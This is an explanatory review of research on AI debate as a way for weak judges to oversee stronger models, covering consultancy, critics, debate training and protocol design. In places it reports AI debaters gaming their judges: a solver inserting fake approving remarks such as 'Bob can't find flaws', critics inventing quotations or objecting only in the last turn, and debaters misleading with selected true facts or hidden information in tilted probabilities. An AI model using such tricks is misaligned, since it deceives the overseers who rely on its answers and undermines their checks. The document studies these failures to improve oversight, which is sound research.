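The 2018 proposal suggested a majority vote of several judges as one remedy for belief bias. Carro and colleagues tested this after collecting the answers, by sorting 216 of their participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. The members of a group never met. With votes weighted by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it, the highest final figure for any procedure with human judges. With a simple majority vote, it rose from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent. After the debate, the two methods differed by two groups out of 72, so there is little reason to weight the votes.

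Voting appears to make debate more effective, since these groups improved by 19 points while their members improved by 13 as individuals, but most of the difference follows from the arithmetic of majority voting. If three independent judges are each right with probability p, the probability that all three or exactly two are right is p³ + 3p²(1 − p). When p rises from 45 to 58 per cent, the majority's accuracy therefore rises from about 43 to 62 per cent. Voting makes such a group less accurate than its members if they are usually wrong, and more accurate if they are usually right. Groups in which most members started with the false general belief were still right only 44 per cent of the time after the debate.

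Group discussion did not improve accuracy. In a separate condition, 127 people read the debate and then discussed it in small groups. They were right 63 per cent of the time before the discussion and 62 per cent after it, though their confidence rose from 66 to 71.

AI panels gained even less from voting. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some told to hold the true belief and some the false one, did not improve significantly when they voted after a debate, and seven copies did no better than three. Forcing the three copies to agree lowered accuracy from 49 to 44 per cent. Copies in the minority tended to give in, somewhat more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Panels of seven different models improved from 58 to 64 per cent when they discussed the debate, while panels of seven identical models got slightly worse. The members of the mixed panels also had different invented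 personalities, so either kind of variety could have caused the improvement.

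## Letting AI debaters choose, change or abandon a position

Suppose a judge agrees with a lone AI adviser 80 per cent of the time, whether the adviser is right or wrong. In assigned consultancy, where an experimenter assigns the adviser's side at random, the judge is right 50 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2). In open consultancy, where the adviser picks its own answer, the judge is right 65 per cent of the time if the adviser is right 75 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2), even though the judge is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If judges who hear a debate are right 62 per cent of the time, debate is 12 percentage points more accurate than assigned consultancy but 3 points less accurate than open consultancy. It is also 13 points less accurate than a judge who always believes the adviser in open consultancy.

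### Which adviser should debate have to beat?

Roger (2024) argued in *Open consultancy* that researchers should compare debate with an adviser that chooses its answer. Developers would train the adviser to pick an answer and defend it, and reward it according to how convincing a non-expert finds the defence. Even a deceitful adviser would then argue for the truth wherever the truth is easier to defend.

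Such an adviser could even work better than a debate. Suppose the judge gives defences of the true answer 60 points out of 100 on average and defences of the false one 50, but any score can swing unpredictably by 30 points. A debate compares the two scores, so the false side will often win by luck. An adviser aiming for the highest score will argue for the truth every time, because it cannot predict the swings and the truth scores higher on average.

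Khan, who had tested more persuasive debaters, disputed this. Someone can argue plausibly that the square root of 3 is rational or that it is irrational, and a judge who hears only one argument may well accept it. In a debate, the judge can compare the two. If the false answer is easier to defend, an adviser trained to convince will defend it every time, whereas an adviser assigned a side at random will at least defend the true answer half the time. Roger answers that one should then toss a coin instead of asking an AI, but that requires knowing which questions have a false answer that is easier to defend.

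Another researcher, who had run debate experiments, replied to Roger that random assignment was justified because the experiments were meant to measure how much a judge learns from each procedure. If an adviser is right 90 per cent of the time, a judge can score 90 per cent by believing everything the adviser says, without supervising anything. Assigned consultancy therefore helps to show whether hearing an opponent informs the judge, while open consultancy is the better comparison for someone deciding whether to use debate.

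Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tried both in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, and credited Roger with open consultancy. They also introduced open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it prefers and the other has to oppose that answer. To avoid generating new arguments, they reused the assigned sessions in which a model happened to be defending the answer it would have chosen. The model's choice was right on 88 per cent of questions about a text hidden from the judge, 84 per cent of questions with nothing hidden, and 71 per cent of questions with images.

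Judges found the lone adviser about equally convincing whether it had chosen the right or the wrong answer. Debate made them much better at rejecting a wrong answer and slightly worse at accepting a right one. Overall, open consultancy did at least about as well as open debate, and better on questions about hidden texts. Rahman and colleagues saw a similar trade-off among AI judges, who did better with a lone adviser than with debate when the adviser was right, and worse when it was wrong.

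How much debate helps the judge depends on how often the adviser is wrong. Suppose debate leads the judge to reject 30 more of every 100 wrong choices, but also 6 more of every 100 right ones. If the adviser is right 84 per cent of the time, the judge gains 4.8 points of accuracy and loses 5.0, so overall accuracy barely changes. If the adviser is right 71 per cent of the time, the judge gains 8.7 points and loses 4.3. Debate may still be worthwhile in the first case if approving a wrong choice does more harm than rejecting a right one.

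Kenton and colleagues also found that judges did worse when the adviser had chosen a wrong answer than when it had been assigned one, probably because a capable model errs on the harder questions. The opening example therefore slightly overstates the accuracy of open consultancy. If the judge followed the adviser's wrong choices 90 per cent of the time instead of 80, accuracy would fall from 65 per cent to 62.5, about the same as in the debate.

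### Do models argue better for what they believe?

A model allowed to choose its side will not necessarily choose the one it believes. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* tested this on moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, such as whether a scientist should keep working on an invention that the military will probably use for mass destruction. The researchers asked four models for their views several times, reworded the questions, and discarded every question on which any model's answer changed, which left 145 of 300.

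They then told each model to persuade a judge, described a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's own view, and asked which side it wanted. The models often switched to the judge's side. Without the description they rarely abandoned their own view. This is a sensible tactic for a model that has orders to persuade, but it means that a chosen position may be no more sincere than an assigned one. (The tactic was wasted here, since the real judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had instructions to be objective.)

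The judge rated all four models more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. The judge did not know what they believed, so any effect of belief must have come through the arguments. In Nemeth's experiments with people, the arguments were scripted, so only the listeners' knowledge of the speaker's role could matter.

But the AI judge may already have shared the debaters' beliefs. On a typical question it picked the same side in 78 per cent of consultancies and about 85 per cent of debates, whoever was arguing. One dilemma was whether a judge should take a bribe to let a guilty defendant go. Most chatbots will say no, and an AI judge will too, so the side the debaters believe will usually win even if they argue no better for it.

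GPT-5 compared arguments that the same model wrote for and against that model's belief, and rated the arguments against it as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. The researchers suggest this is because lying takes effort, at least in people, and produces more elaborate stories. Another possibility is that an unpopular position needs more explaining. The ratings of persuasiveness and quality both compare arguments for opposite positions, so they can't separate the effect of belief from the effect of the position. Having two models that disagree argue the same side of a question would come closer to separating the two effects. The questions also have no right answers, so the experiment can't show whether debaters who believe their claims help a judge find the truth.

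The clearest result is that the second debater won significantly more than half the debates in five of the six pairings of models when it could read the first debater's argument before replying in each round. Kenton and colleagues had found that speaking order made no significant difference to accuracy. Both results can be true, because a bias towards the second speaker raises accuracy when the honest debater speaks second and lowers it when the honest debater speaks first.

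### A critic that is free to agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), neither debater is assigned a side. One model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution. A second, the critic, reads the solution and decides whether to agree. A weaker judge, which can see the whole problem, then decides whether the solution is right. The paper mainly compares this setup with open consultancy, which has no critic.

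The researchers added mathematics problems in June. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, reports the scores below. They are macro-F1 scores out of 100, which average the judge's separate scores on right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

| Problems | Debaters / judge | Solution only | Solution and its defence | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
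|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
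| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

Full debate reliably beat open consultancy in five of the eight rows: both logic rows, the first code row and the first two maths rows. But in maths, all three judges did worse after seeing the proposer's defence than when they saw only the solution. With gpt-oss, adding the critic only brought the judge back to its solution-only performance.

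In the three successful rows on logic and code, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. Opus 4.5 also rejected too many right solutions when it saw only the solution, and adding the critic's opening view made it 33 percentage points more likely to accept right ones. An assigned opponent could not have done this because it would have had to attack every solution.

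Because this critic is allowed to agree, its disagreement is a warning that something may be wrong, as a sincere dissenter's would be. Many of these judges seem to have benefited from that warning without following the argument. On the successful logic and code rows, judges who saw the critic's opening scored within 3 points of the critic.

The May paper puts more weight on how the judge uses the argument. The researchers coded transcripts of correct verdicts for whether the judge had checked anything itself. In the successful rows, it had done so in 91 to 100 per cent of debates. The gpt-oss judge checked in 82 per cent of consultancies but only 31 per cent of debates, where it mostly summarised what the two sides had said. The smallest Qwen judge checked in 67 per cent of consultancies and 53 per cent of debates. In these two rows the critic was also no better than the judge at telling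 right solutions from wrong, so it could have given little help even to a judge that checked carefully. Five pairs of models and problems are too few to show whether the judge's checking or the critic's greater accuracy matters more.

Checking may achieve little if the judge adopts the critic's answer anyway. In June, Elasky and colleagues reported that the stronger Qwen judge's recall, a measure of how many solutions it labelled correctly, was 88 per cent when the critic was right and 47 per cent when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop must come from the difficulty of the questions, because critics make mistakes on hard ones. But the researchers concluded that judges were probably accepting the critic's answer without scrutiny, despite instructions to treat both sides critically.

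That would explain why rebuttals added nothing. In the successful logic and code rows, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. Adding a second, independent proposer that defended its own solution made no significant difference to the larger Qwen judge and made the smallest one worse. One critique seems to be enough, at least when nobody is training the models.

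The size of the benefit depends heavily on the judge. On code, the larger Qwen critic raised the score by 14 points over open consultancy. The judge had been instructed to be suspicious of the proposer's defence, and removing that instruction halved the benefit to 7 points. With a judge as strong as the debaters, the benefit was 3 points with the instruction and 2 without it, and the 2-point benefit could be due to chance. The score after debate hardly changed across the four versions, so the benefit shrank mainly because the judge did better without debate.

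### Is it still debate?

Julian Michael, who had worked on debates about hidden stories, commented that this arrangement "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning an examiner with extra help. He wanted to know how well judges cope when the two sides are real opponents, and doubted that a cooperative critic could show that. He also questioned the scoring. Macro-F1 gives a higher score to a judge who approves about half the solutions than to one who approves nearly all of them, even if both are guessing, and judges approve more solutions when they have a lone adviser.

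Elasky and colleagues had a good answer to the concern about scoring. They calculated what judges would score on the code problems if they guessed, approving solutions as often as the real judges did. Guessing would have scored 49.8 after debate and 48.7 after consultancy, a gap of about 1 point, compared with a measured gap of 14. Ordinary accuracy also rose in all five successful rows, by between 2.5 and 10.9 points. The team had avoided using accuracy as the main measure because it can overrate a judge who approves everything. Such a judge would have been right 61 per cent of the time in the Opus experiment.

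They conceded the other point, calling their format collaborative rather than adversarial, and said they hoped to train models in both formats. Michael's objection matters most if the AI systems may be trying to deceive the judge. A critic that is free to agree can help a wrong solution pass by endorsing it, whereas an assigned opponent has to argue against it, though it can deliberately argue badly. Even critics with no apparent intent to deceive made most of their mistakes by approving wrong solutions. The critic also came from the same family of models as the judge, so the two may well miss the same errors.

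### When both debaters are wrong

Debaters who choose their own positions can both be wrong, which cannot happen when one is assigned the true answer and the other a false one. If both are wrong, a judge who has to pick a winner cannot be right. If two debaters are each right 75 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on about 6 per cent of questions. If they always make the same mistakes, as two copies of one model might, both are wrong on 25 per cent.

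In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako tested debates in which each debater wrote its own solution and the judge could reject both. On programming problems that both GPT-5-mini debaters got wrong, the judge, GPT-5-nano, was right 11 per cent of the time after a debate and 62 per cent of the time when each model defended its solution separately. The judge approved 90 per cent of wrong solutions after a debate, 39 per cent after two separate defences, and 30 per cent when it saw only the solutions. Elasky and Nakasako suggested that seeing two confident debaters answer each other leads the judge to conclude that one of them must be right.

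The May paper instead points to errors in the benchmark. The researchers reviewed its 1,140 problems and found at least one flaw in 646. One problem requires a value for each day in a date range, including the first and last days, so 1 to 10 January should give ten values. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge approved them, but the test accepted only nine, and both debaters and the judge were marked wrong. Some of the verdicts counted among the judge's worst failures may therefore have been correct.

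It is hard to say how many. The paper's explanation is that a critic can use a faulty test to argue against good code, but that should make a judge reject too much, and this judge approved too much. The benchmark also can't account for all of February's results. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons. Only eight of the 16 used the programming problems, so at least three of the losses were on logic puzzles, which do not depend on those tests. Repeating the experiment on corrected problems would show how much of the effect is real. The researchers have since dropped both the benchmark and the two-proposer format, after noticing that debaters judged only on their own solutions have little reason to engage with each other.

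### Debaters that may change their minds

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let two AI advisers settle their disagreements themselves. The advisers first answer a difficult multiple-choice question separately. If their answers differ, each looks for the crux, the premise or step on which the disagreement depends, and then either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They continue for up to five turns, and then a much weaker judge reads the exchange and answers the question. In the comparison debates, the advisers also chose their answers but could not change them.

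| Procedure | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two advisers who argue separately | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| The better adviser's first answer | 64.6% |

The researchers kept only the 620 questions on which exactly one adviser was right, so choosing between the two answers at random would have scored 50 per cent. Debate did no better than that, and in eight of the twelve combinations of advisers, judge and question set it did worse than showing the judge two separate arguments. The 13-point advantage of disagreement resolution is therefore over a procedure that did not help these judges choose between the advisers.

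Always believing the better adviser would have been more accurate than any of the procedures. This requires knowing which adviser is better, but it was the same model on all three sets of questions, so a record of past answers might have been enough to identify it.

The results also varied with the advisers. With GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, disagreement resolution scored 67.6 per cent, compared with 54.6 per cent for separate arguments. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, it scored 56.5 per cent, slightly below the 59.3 per cent for separate arguments. GPT-4o changed its answer very readily. In half of its decisions it switched from the wrong answer to the right one, but in more than a third it switched from the right answer to the wrong one.

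Leaving out the questions on which the advisers agree makes the benefit of disagreement resolution over debate look larger than it would be in use. Suppose that out of 100 questions, both advisers are right on 50, both give the same wrong answer on 20, and exactly one is right on 30. If the judge accepts whatever they agree on, replacing debate with disagreement resolution raises the number of right answers from about 65 to 69. The 20 shared mistakes remain because the advisers don't disagree on those questions.

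The advisers reached agreement on at least 96 per cent of the disputed questions, and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. In effect, the advisers made the decision, which suits a judge too weak to follow the argument. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, the weakest judges did about 6 points better with disagreement resolution than with debate, while stronger judges did about 3 points better with debate. But when the advisers agreed on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap", the judge almost never rejected that answer.

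A dishonest model seems likely to damage disagreement resolution more than debate, although Jiang and colleagues, who assume that the advisers are honest, write that it would damage both similarly. In a debate, an honest adviser has to keep defending its answer, so the judge at least knows there are two answers to consider. In disagreement resolution, a persuasive liar only has to win over the other adviser, and the advisers in the study often gave up right answers even when nobody was trying to deceive them. The judge can still read the earlier turns, but a judge who accepts nearly every agreement is unlikely to use them.

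## Training AI debaters to win

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems, but most later experiments had already trained models argue. When debate is used for training, the judge's verdict serves as the reward. A model attempts the same problem several times, the judge scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Over many problems, the model learns to produce whatever the judge approves, including arguments the judge approves by mistake.

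Suppose a judge approves 20 per cent of wrong solutions, but 60 per cent of those with the answer labelled "a standard result". A finished model may use the phrase occasionally, but a model in training will use it more often each time it works, until most of its wrong solutions contain it. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting higher scores by exploiting errors in the scoring, without doing the task better.

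How much the model improves depends on the gap between the rewards for right and wrong solutions. If the judge approves 90 per cent of right solutions and 20 per cent of wrong ones, a right solution earns 0.7 more reward on average than a wrong one. If a trick leads the judge to approve 95 per cent of both, a right solution earns no extra reward. Debate training adds an opponent in the hope that it will expose the trick.

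### Arguing for an assigned answer

A 2023 attempt to train debaters did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) had more success in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Two copies of a small language model read a story that the judge could not see. One copy defended the right answer to a question about the story, and the other defended a wrong answer. Training rewarded each speech according to the judge's confidence in the speaker's side. The judge became 4 percentage points more accurate as the debaters improved, although training did not reward them for the judge's accuracy. Training a lone consultant, which argues for one answer without an opponent, did not produce a similar gain.

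After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before, while the consultants mostly repeated themselves. But the debaters' replies to each other seem to have mattered little. The judge was right 77 per cent of the time after a debate and 75 per cent of the time after reading speeches for both sides by consultants who never saw each other's arguments.

This kind of training can improve only the arguments, because the researchers supply the answers. To get a model that solves problems better, developers have to let it choose its own answer.

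### A solver and its critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained one model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, as both solver and critic. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. The solver wrote a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem, and the critic read it and wrote a short critique. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the solver's final answer was right, and this judge stayed the same throughout. Both players could reason privately before writing.

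The judge voted eight times on each exchange. If six votes went to the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. Apart from penalties for length and formatting, the two rewards added up to one, so the critic gained only what the solver lost. The researchers used the true answers to measure the results but not to train the debaters. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The solver started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

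| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge who reads the solution only | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge who reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% | Stayed level |
| The true answers | 77.3% | Stayed level |

The critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the judge's rewards and the true answers. The gain is only 2 points in absolute terms, based on four runs with a critic and three without. The researchers calculate a 99.9 per cent probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

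The fall in accuracy after the peak matters more, because a developer without the correct answers can't see when it starts and so can't stop training at the right moment.

Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right. If the judge approves 70 of the right ones and 5 of the wrong ones, the coefficient is 0.73. If it later approves 74 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones, 79 per cent of its verdicts are still right, but the coefficient drops to 0.34. In the experiment, the coefficient fell steadily without a critic and held up for much longer with one.

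The solver that trained alone learned to add remarks in the voice of the judge or of an approving critic. When training was 30 per cent complete, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained such remarks. In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a pile during the day, and a secretary types them from the top. Letter 8 is finished by lunchtime, and the solver had to work out how many typing orders are possible after lunch. It assumed that the secretary would always type letter 9 next, and answered 128. The right answer is 704, because letter 9 may already be finished or may arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others. The solution included the remark "Bob can't find flaws", although this run had no critic called Bob, and the judge approved the solution.

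Slower training may explain some of debate's stability. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver, so the solver had less chance to adapt to the judge. Training a solver alone at the same slow pace would show how much the critic contributed.

It is also unclear how much the critic needs to learn. In preliminary runs, training with a fixed critic worked no better than training without one. But Kenton and colleagues also cite a simulation of debate training in which adding a critic raised the solver's accuracy and improving that critic added little.

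### What the critic was told and what it was paid for

The critic's default instructions called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions and report only errors that changed the answer. A second set of instructions told it to present the strongest evidence against every solution and, if it found no error, to point the judge to the part most worth checking.

Critics with either set of instructions ended up behaving the same way. Early in training they often conceded that a solution was right, and by the end they rarely did. A critic earns nothing if it concedes and all eight votes go to the solver, but it earns 0.25 if it quibbles and wins two votes. Some objections identified real gaps in the reasoning, while others were nitpicks, such as asking whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The researchers pooled the runs and don't report accuracy separately for each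 set of instructions, so the solver might still have learned slightly more from one critic than the other.

The reward therefore assigned the critic a side even when its instructions did not. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, an untrained critic that is free to agree helps only if it can tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge can, and the judge checks what it says. Checking matters even more when a critic objects to nearly everything, because its disagreement alone doesn't indicate that a solution is wrong.

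Developers could instead reward the critic when the judge reaches the right verdict, but they would need to know the correct answers. When Kenton and colleagues tried this, the critic learned only slowly to convince the judge of the truth. It did learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones when that was its only task, so persuading this judge seems to have been harder.

The reward also overrode instructions to deceive. The researchers told some solvers to write convincing solutions with wrong answers. At first the solvers obeyed, sometimes clumsily, with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later they ignored the instruction, and their peak accuracy was similar to that of solvers with ordinary instructions. This is a fairly mild test, since a tendency to deceive learned in earlier training might be much harder to remove.

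Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, argue that the training can serve its purpose even if the critic lies. Developers keep only the solver's first answer from the debate, so the critic's honesty matters only in how it affects the solver.

### Why the critic had a word limit

In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. The solver had nothing to learn from because it almost always lost, whether or not its answer was right, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that its accuracy collapsed.

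The researchers therefore set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised critiques in proportion to how far they exceeded the limit. All three limits gave similar results, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold type and occasionally dominated the game.

A short critique can be enough to expose an error. One solution put the minimum of an expression at a point where three positive numbers added up to about 3.62. The critic explained in under 100 words that no three numbers satisfying the problem's conditions had that sum, and the judge rejected the solution. But a reader can see some errors only by following several steps together. A critic may need more than 150 words to explain these errors, so the limit can suppress valid objections along with bluster.

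A limit does not stop a critic from bluffing either. When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and restricting its written verdict to fewer than 50 words, the critic routinely invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply made this judge more reliable and raised the solver's accuracy almost to the level it reached with the normal judge and no reply. A reply brought no benefit with the normal judge.

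### Critics that fooled the judge

Wells and colleagues (2026) trained a solver and a critic in a similar way at about the same time, but their judge became less reliable. The critic learned to condemn every solution harshly, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In a four-turn version, the critic learned to call the solution correct at first, then condemn it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The solver's accuracy still rose.

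A solver can learn from a judge that is often wrong. If a judge approves 30 per cent of right solutions and 10 per cent of wrong ones, it rejects most right solutions, but they still earn three times as much reward on average as wrong ones. Nobody should rely on such a judge's verdicts for anything other than training the solver.

Kenton and colleagues think the task and the model explain much of the difference. Wells and colleagues used the open model Qwen3-30B on easier problems, where it was already near its best at both solving problems and judging solutions. They limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (roughly 550 words), which Kenton and colleagues regard as an artificial way to make room for improvement. A critic with little left to learn about finding errors may gain more from learning rhetoric. The Google DeepMind model had harder problems and could still improve at both tasks.

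The rules also differed. The critics trained by Wells and colleagues could write well over 150 words, and they most easily fooled a small judge model, Llama 3.1 8B. The same problem appeared more slowly with a stronger judge. The published results come from one run of each version, so it is hard to say which difference mattered most.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

A trained critic would also struggle with the untraceable flaws in the 2020 physics debates. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano call arguments built around such flaws obfuscated arguments. When two debaters disagree about the number of primes below a million, the honest one can always say which half of the range contains the error. But a dishonest debater could instead claim that RSA-2048 is prime. This 617-digit number is known not to be prime, but nobody has published its factors. The dishonest debater can pick some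 number X and assert that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and none above it. At least one of these assertions is false, but the honest debater can't reliably say which without being able to factor the number.

Telling the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere doesn't help an honest debater, because a dishonest opponent can say the same about a long honest argument. Suppose two arguments have 1,000 steps each, and one contains a single false step. A judge who checks 20 steps at random will find nothing wrong with the sound argument, and 98 per cent of the time will find nothing wrong with the flawed one either. Barnes and Christiano could construct arguments of this kind for every physics question they were studying.

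*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules under which the critic does not have to find the flaw to win. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the critic, called the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. If neither side can locate the flaw, the prover cannot show that any probability is wrong, so the estimator wins.

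Doubt can also defeat a sound argument. Suppose a conclusion needs ten independent claims to be true, and the estimator gives each a probability of 90 per cent. The conclusion has a probability of only 35 per cent. At 99 per cent for each claim, it would be 90 per cent. An argument that needs only any seven of the ten claims is much less sensitive to doubt about each one. Its conclusion has a probability of about 99 per cent even when each claim is at 90 per cent.

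Brown-Cohen and colleagues call arguments that survive such small changes stable. They prove that an honest prover can always win if it has a stable argument made of claims it can settle. They also prove that an honest estimator with a comparable amount of computation wins on average against a dishonest prover, even if the argument is unstable. However, the rules reject a true answer if the prover can find only unstable arguments for it. In the physics debates, the honest side often needed the judge to be at least 99 per cent sure of a single step, so the rules could exclude many useful arguments.

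The main theorem in an earlier version had an error in the definition of stability, which the researchers have since corrected. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models under these rules on questions about long texts. They report misaligned incentives even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

### True statements that mislead

A debater can also mislead a judge without saying anything false. Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters could make a series of true claims that together suggested a wrong answer. An opponent who had to challenge one claim had no false claim to pick. To fix this, they added a question to each round about which answer the claims supported, so that the honest debater could challenge the implication.

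Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, describe a problem that remains even if the judge reaches the right verdict. Suppose a debater correctly persuades officials that a building in another country is a reactor, but chooses true details that also make an attack from that country seem imminent. The officials then leave with a second belief that nobody examined. A reward based on the verdict does not discourage this.

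In a mathematical model by Holland and colleagues, a debater reports a series of probabilities and loses if an opponent catches a large error. Small errors are not penalized, so the debater can tilt every report slightly to convey information about something outside the question. Doubling the tilt roughly quadruples the information, and the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The researchers propose checking several rounds together for errors that persist in one direction. This limits the tilting but requires more work from the judge. It would not stop a debater from choosing which true facts to mention.

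## Designing a debate protocol from this evidence

Analysts may keep quiet because dissent could hurt their chances of promotion. An AI debater has no career to protect, but training can still make it too agreeable. When Jiang and colleagues let two AI advisers change their answers, GPT-4o was about as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one.

A designer can also ask another copy of a model what it would answer without an assigned side. Nobody can do that with a person who has already started preparing a case. A protocol can therefore treat sincere dissent as a warning and still assign an objector when nobody dissents. The designer should ask before describing the judge, because Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, found that models often drop their own view for the one they expect the judge to hold. Two copies of one model are equally skilled,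 unlike the junior analysts and famous outsiders who met in 1976, although a model may still argue better for what it believes.

Researchers can also easily repeat AI debates on questions with known answers. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 verdicts from AI models for their 2026 study of human and AI judges. By contrast, Israel's warnings of September 2023 count as a single judgment, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) did not try to settle which team was right. Cases like these can show how a procedure fails, but not how often. Experiments are limited in a different way, because researchers can only score questions with known answers, and people need debate most when they don't know the answer.

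Training can also teach AI debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses. A barrister may learn a judge's habits over years, but a model in training gets thousands of attempts and a score after each one. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably produce debaters that exploit the judge by default, unless developers restrict them. Developers should therefore test debaters with a second judge whose scores weren't used in training.

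Shared mistakes are almost the same problem in AI debate as in human institutions. In 2002 every US intelligence agency accepted the mistaken main judgment on Iraq's chemical weapons, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two AI models often give the same wrong answer, especially when both are accurate. In either setting, an objection also achieves nothing if the decision-maker can ignore it.

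### Whether to hold a debate

If someone can check an answer by running the code or looking up the record, they should do that instead of setting up a debate. Otherwise, the designer should first test the critic and judge on a few hundred questions with known answers. Debate is worth trying if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic writes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* proposes this audit because debate helped only the pairs of models that met both conditions. Five pairs are weak evidence, but the audit takes little work.

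The designer should repeat the audit whenever a model changes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared AI judges on four sets of judgments and found that no judge was best on all of them. Moving from one MiniMax model to the next release never produced a reliable improvement.

### Who argues for what

The best protocol probably mixes chosen and assigned sides. Two advisers answer separately, and each defends its own answer if they disagree. If they agree, the protocol assigns a third model to object.

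The case for letting advisers choose whether to object is fairly good, because an objection from a critic that is free to agree is a warning. The case for adding an assigned objector depends on how often agreement is misleading. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed tests in which GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, answered hard science questions 50 times each. On 77 per cent of the questions, at least four-fifths of its answers were the same, and on nearly half of those, the majority answer was wrong. Newer models will get more of these questions right, but a model can still give the same wrong answer consistently.

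Asking the advisers how sure they are may not help either. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, GLM-4.6's calibration scores imply that its reported confidence was high almost every time, whether it had just switched to the right answer or away from it.

None of these experiments tested an objector that appears only after the advisers agree, so this part of the design is a guess. Suppose they agree on 1,000 answers, 900 of them right. The objector persuades the judge to send 50 of the wrong answers and 90 of the right ones to a human expert. The expert reads 140 cases and catches 50 errors, whereas 140 random cases would contain about 14. That would be a good use of the expert's time, even though most of the objections were mistaken.

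Advisers from different companies may make fewer of the same mistakes, but one may argue better than the other. Copies of one model are equally skilled but share more blind spots. A reasonable design would use different models to produce the answers, then swap their sides in the pilot to measure any mismatch in skill. The evidence that such a mismatch matters is weak, and comes mainly from the Senate committee's complaint about the 1976 contest.

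### What the judge sees and may decide

The judge should be able to choose "neither" when both answers look wrong, and "not enough evidence" when the arguments do not settle the matter. The case for allowing "neither" is very strong because both advisers can be wrong, but the evidence that judges will use it well is poor. In the February 2026 debates, GPT-5-nano could reject both solutions and still approved most of the wrong ones.

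A judge might also choose "not enough evidence" for every hard question. A scoring rule can discourage this. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 2 and "not enough evidence" scores 0, a judge with probability p of being right expects p − 2(1 − p) points from answering, which is positive only when p is above two-thirds. An organisation can raise the penalty if errors would be more harmful to it.

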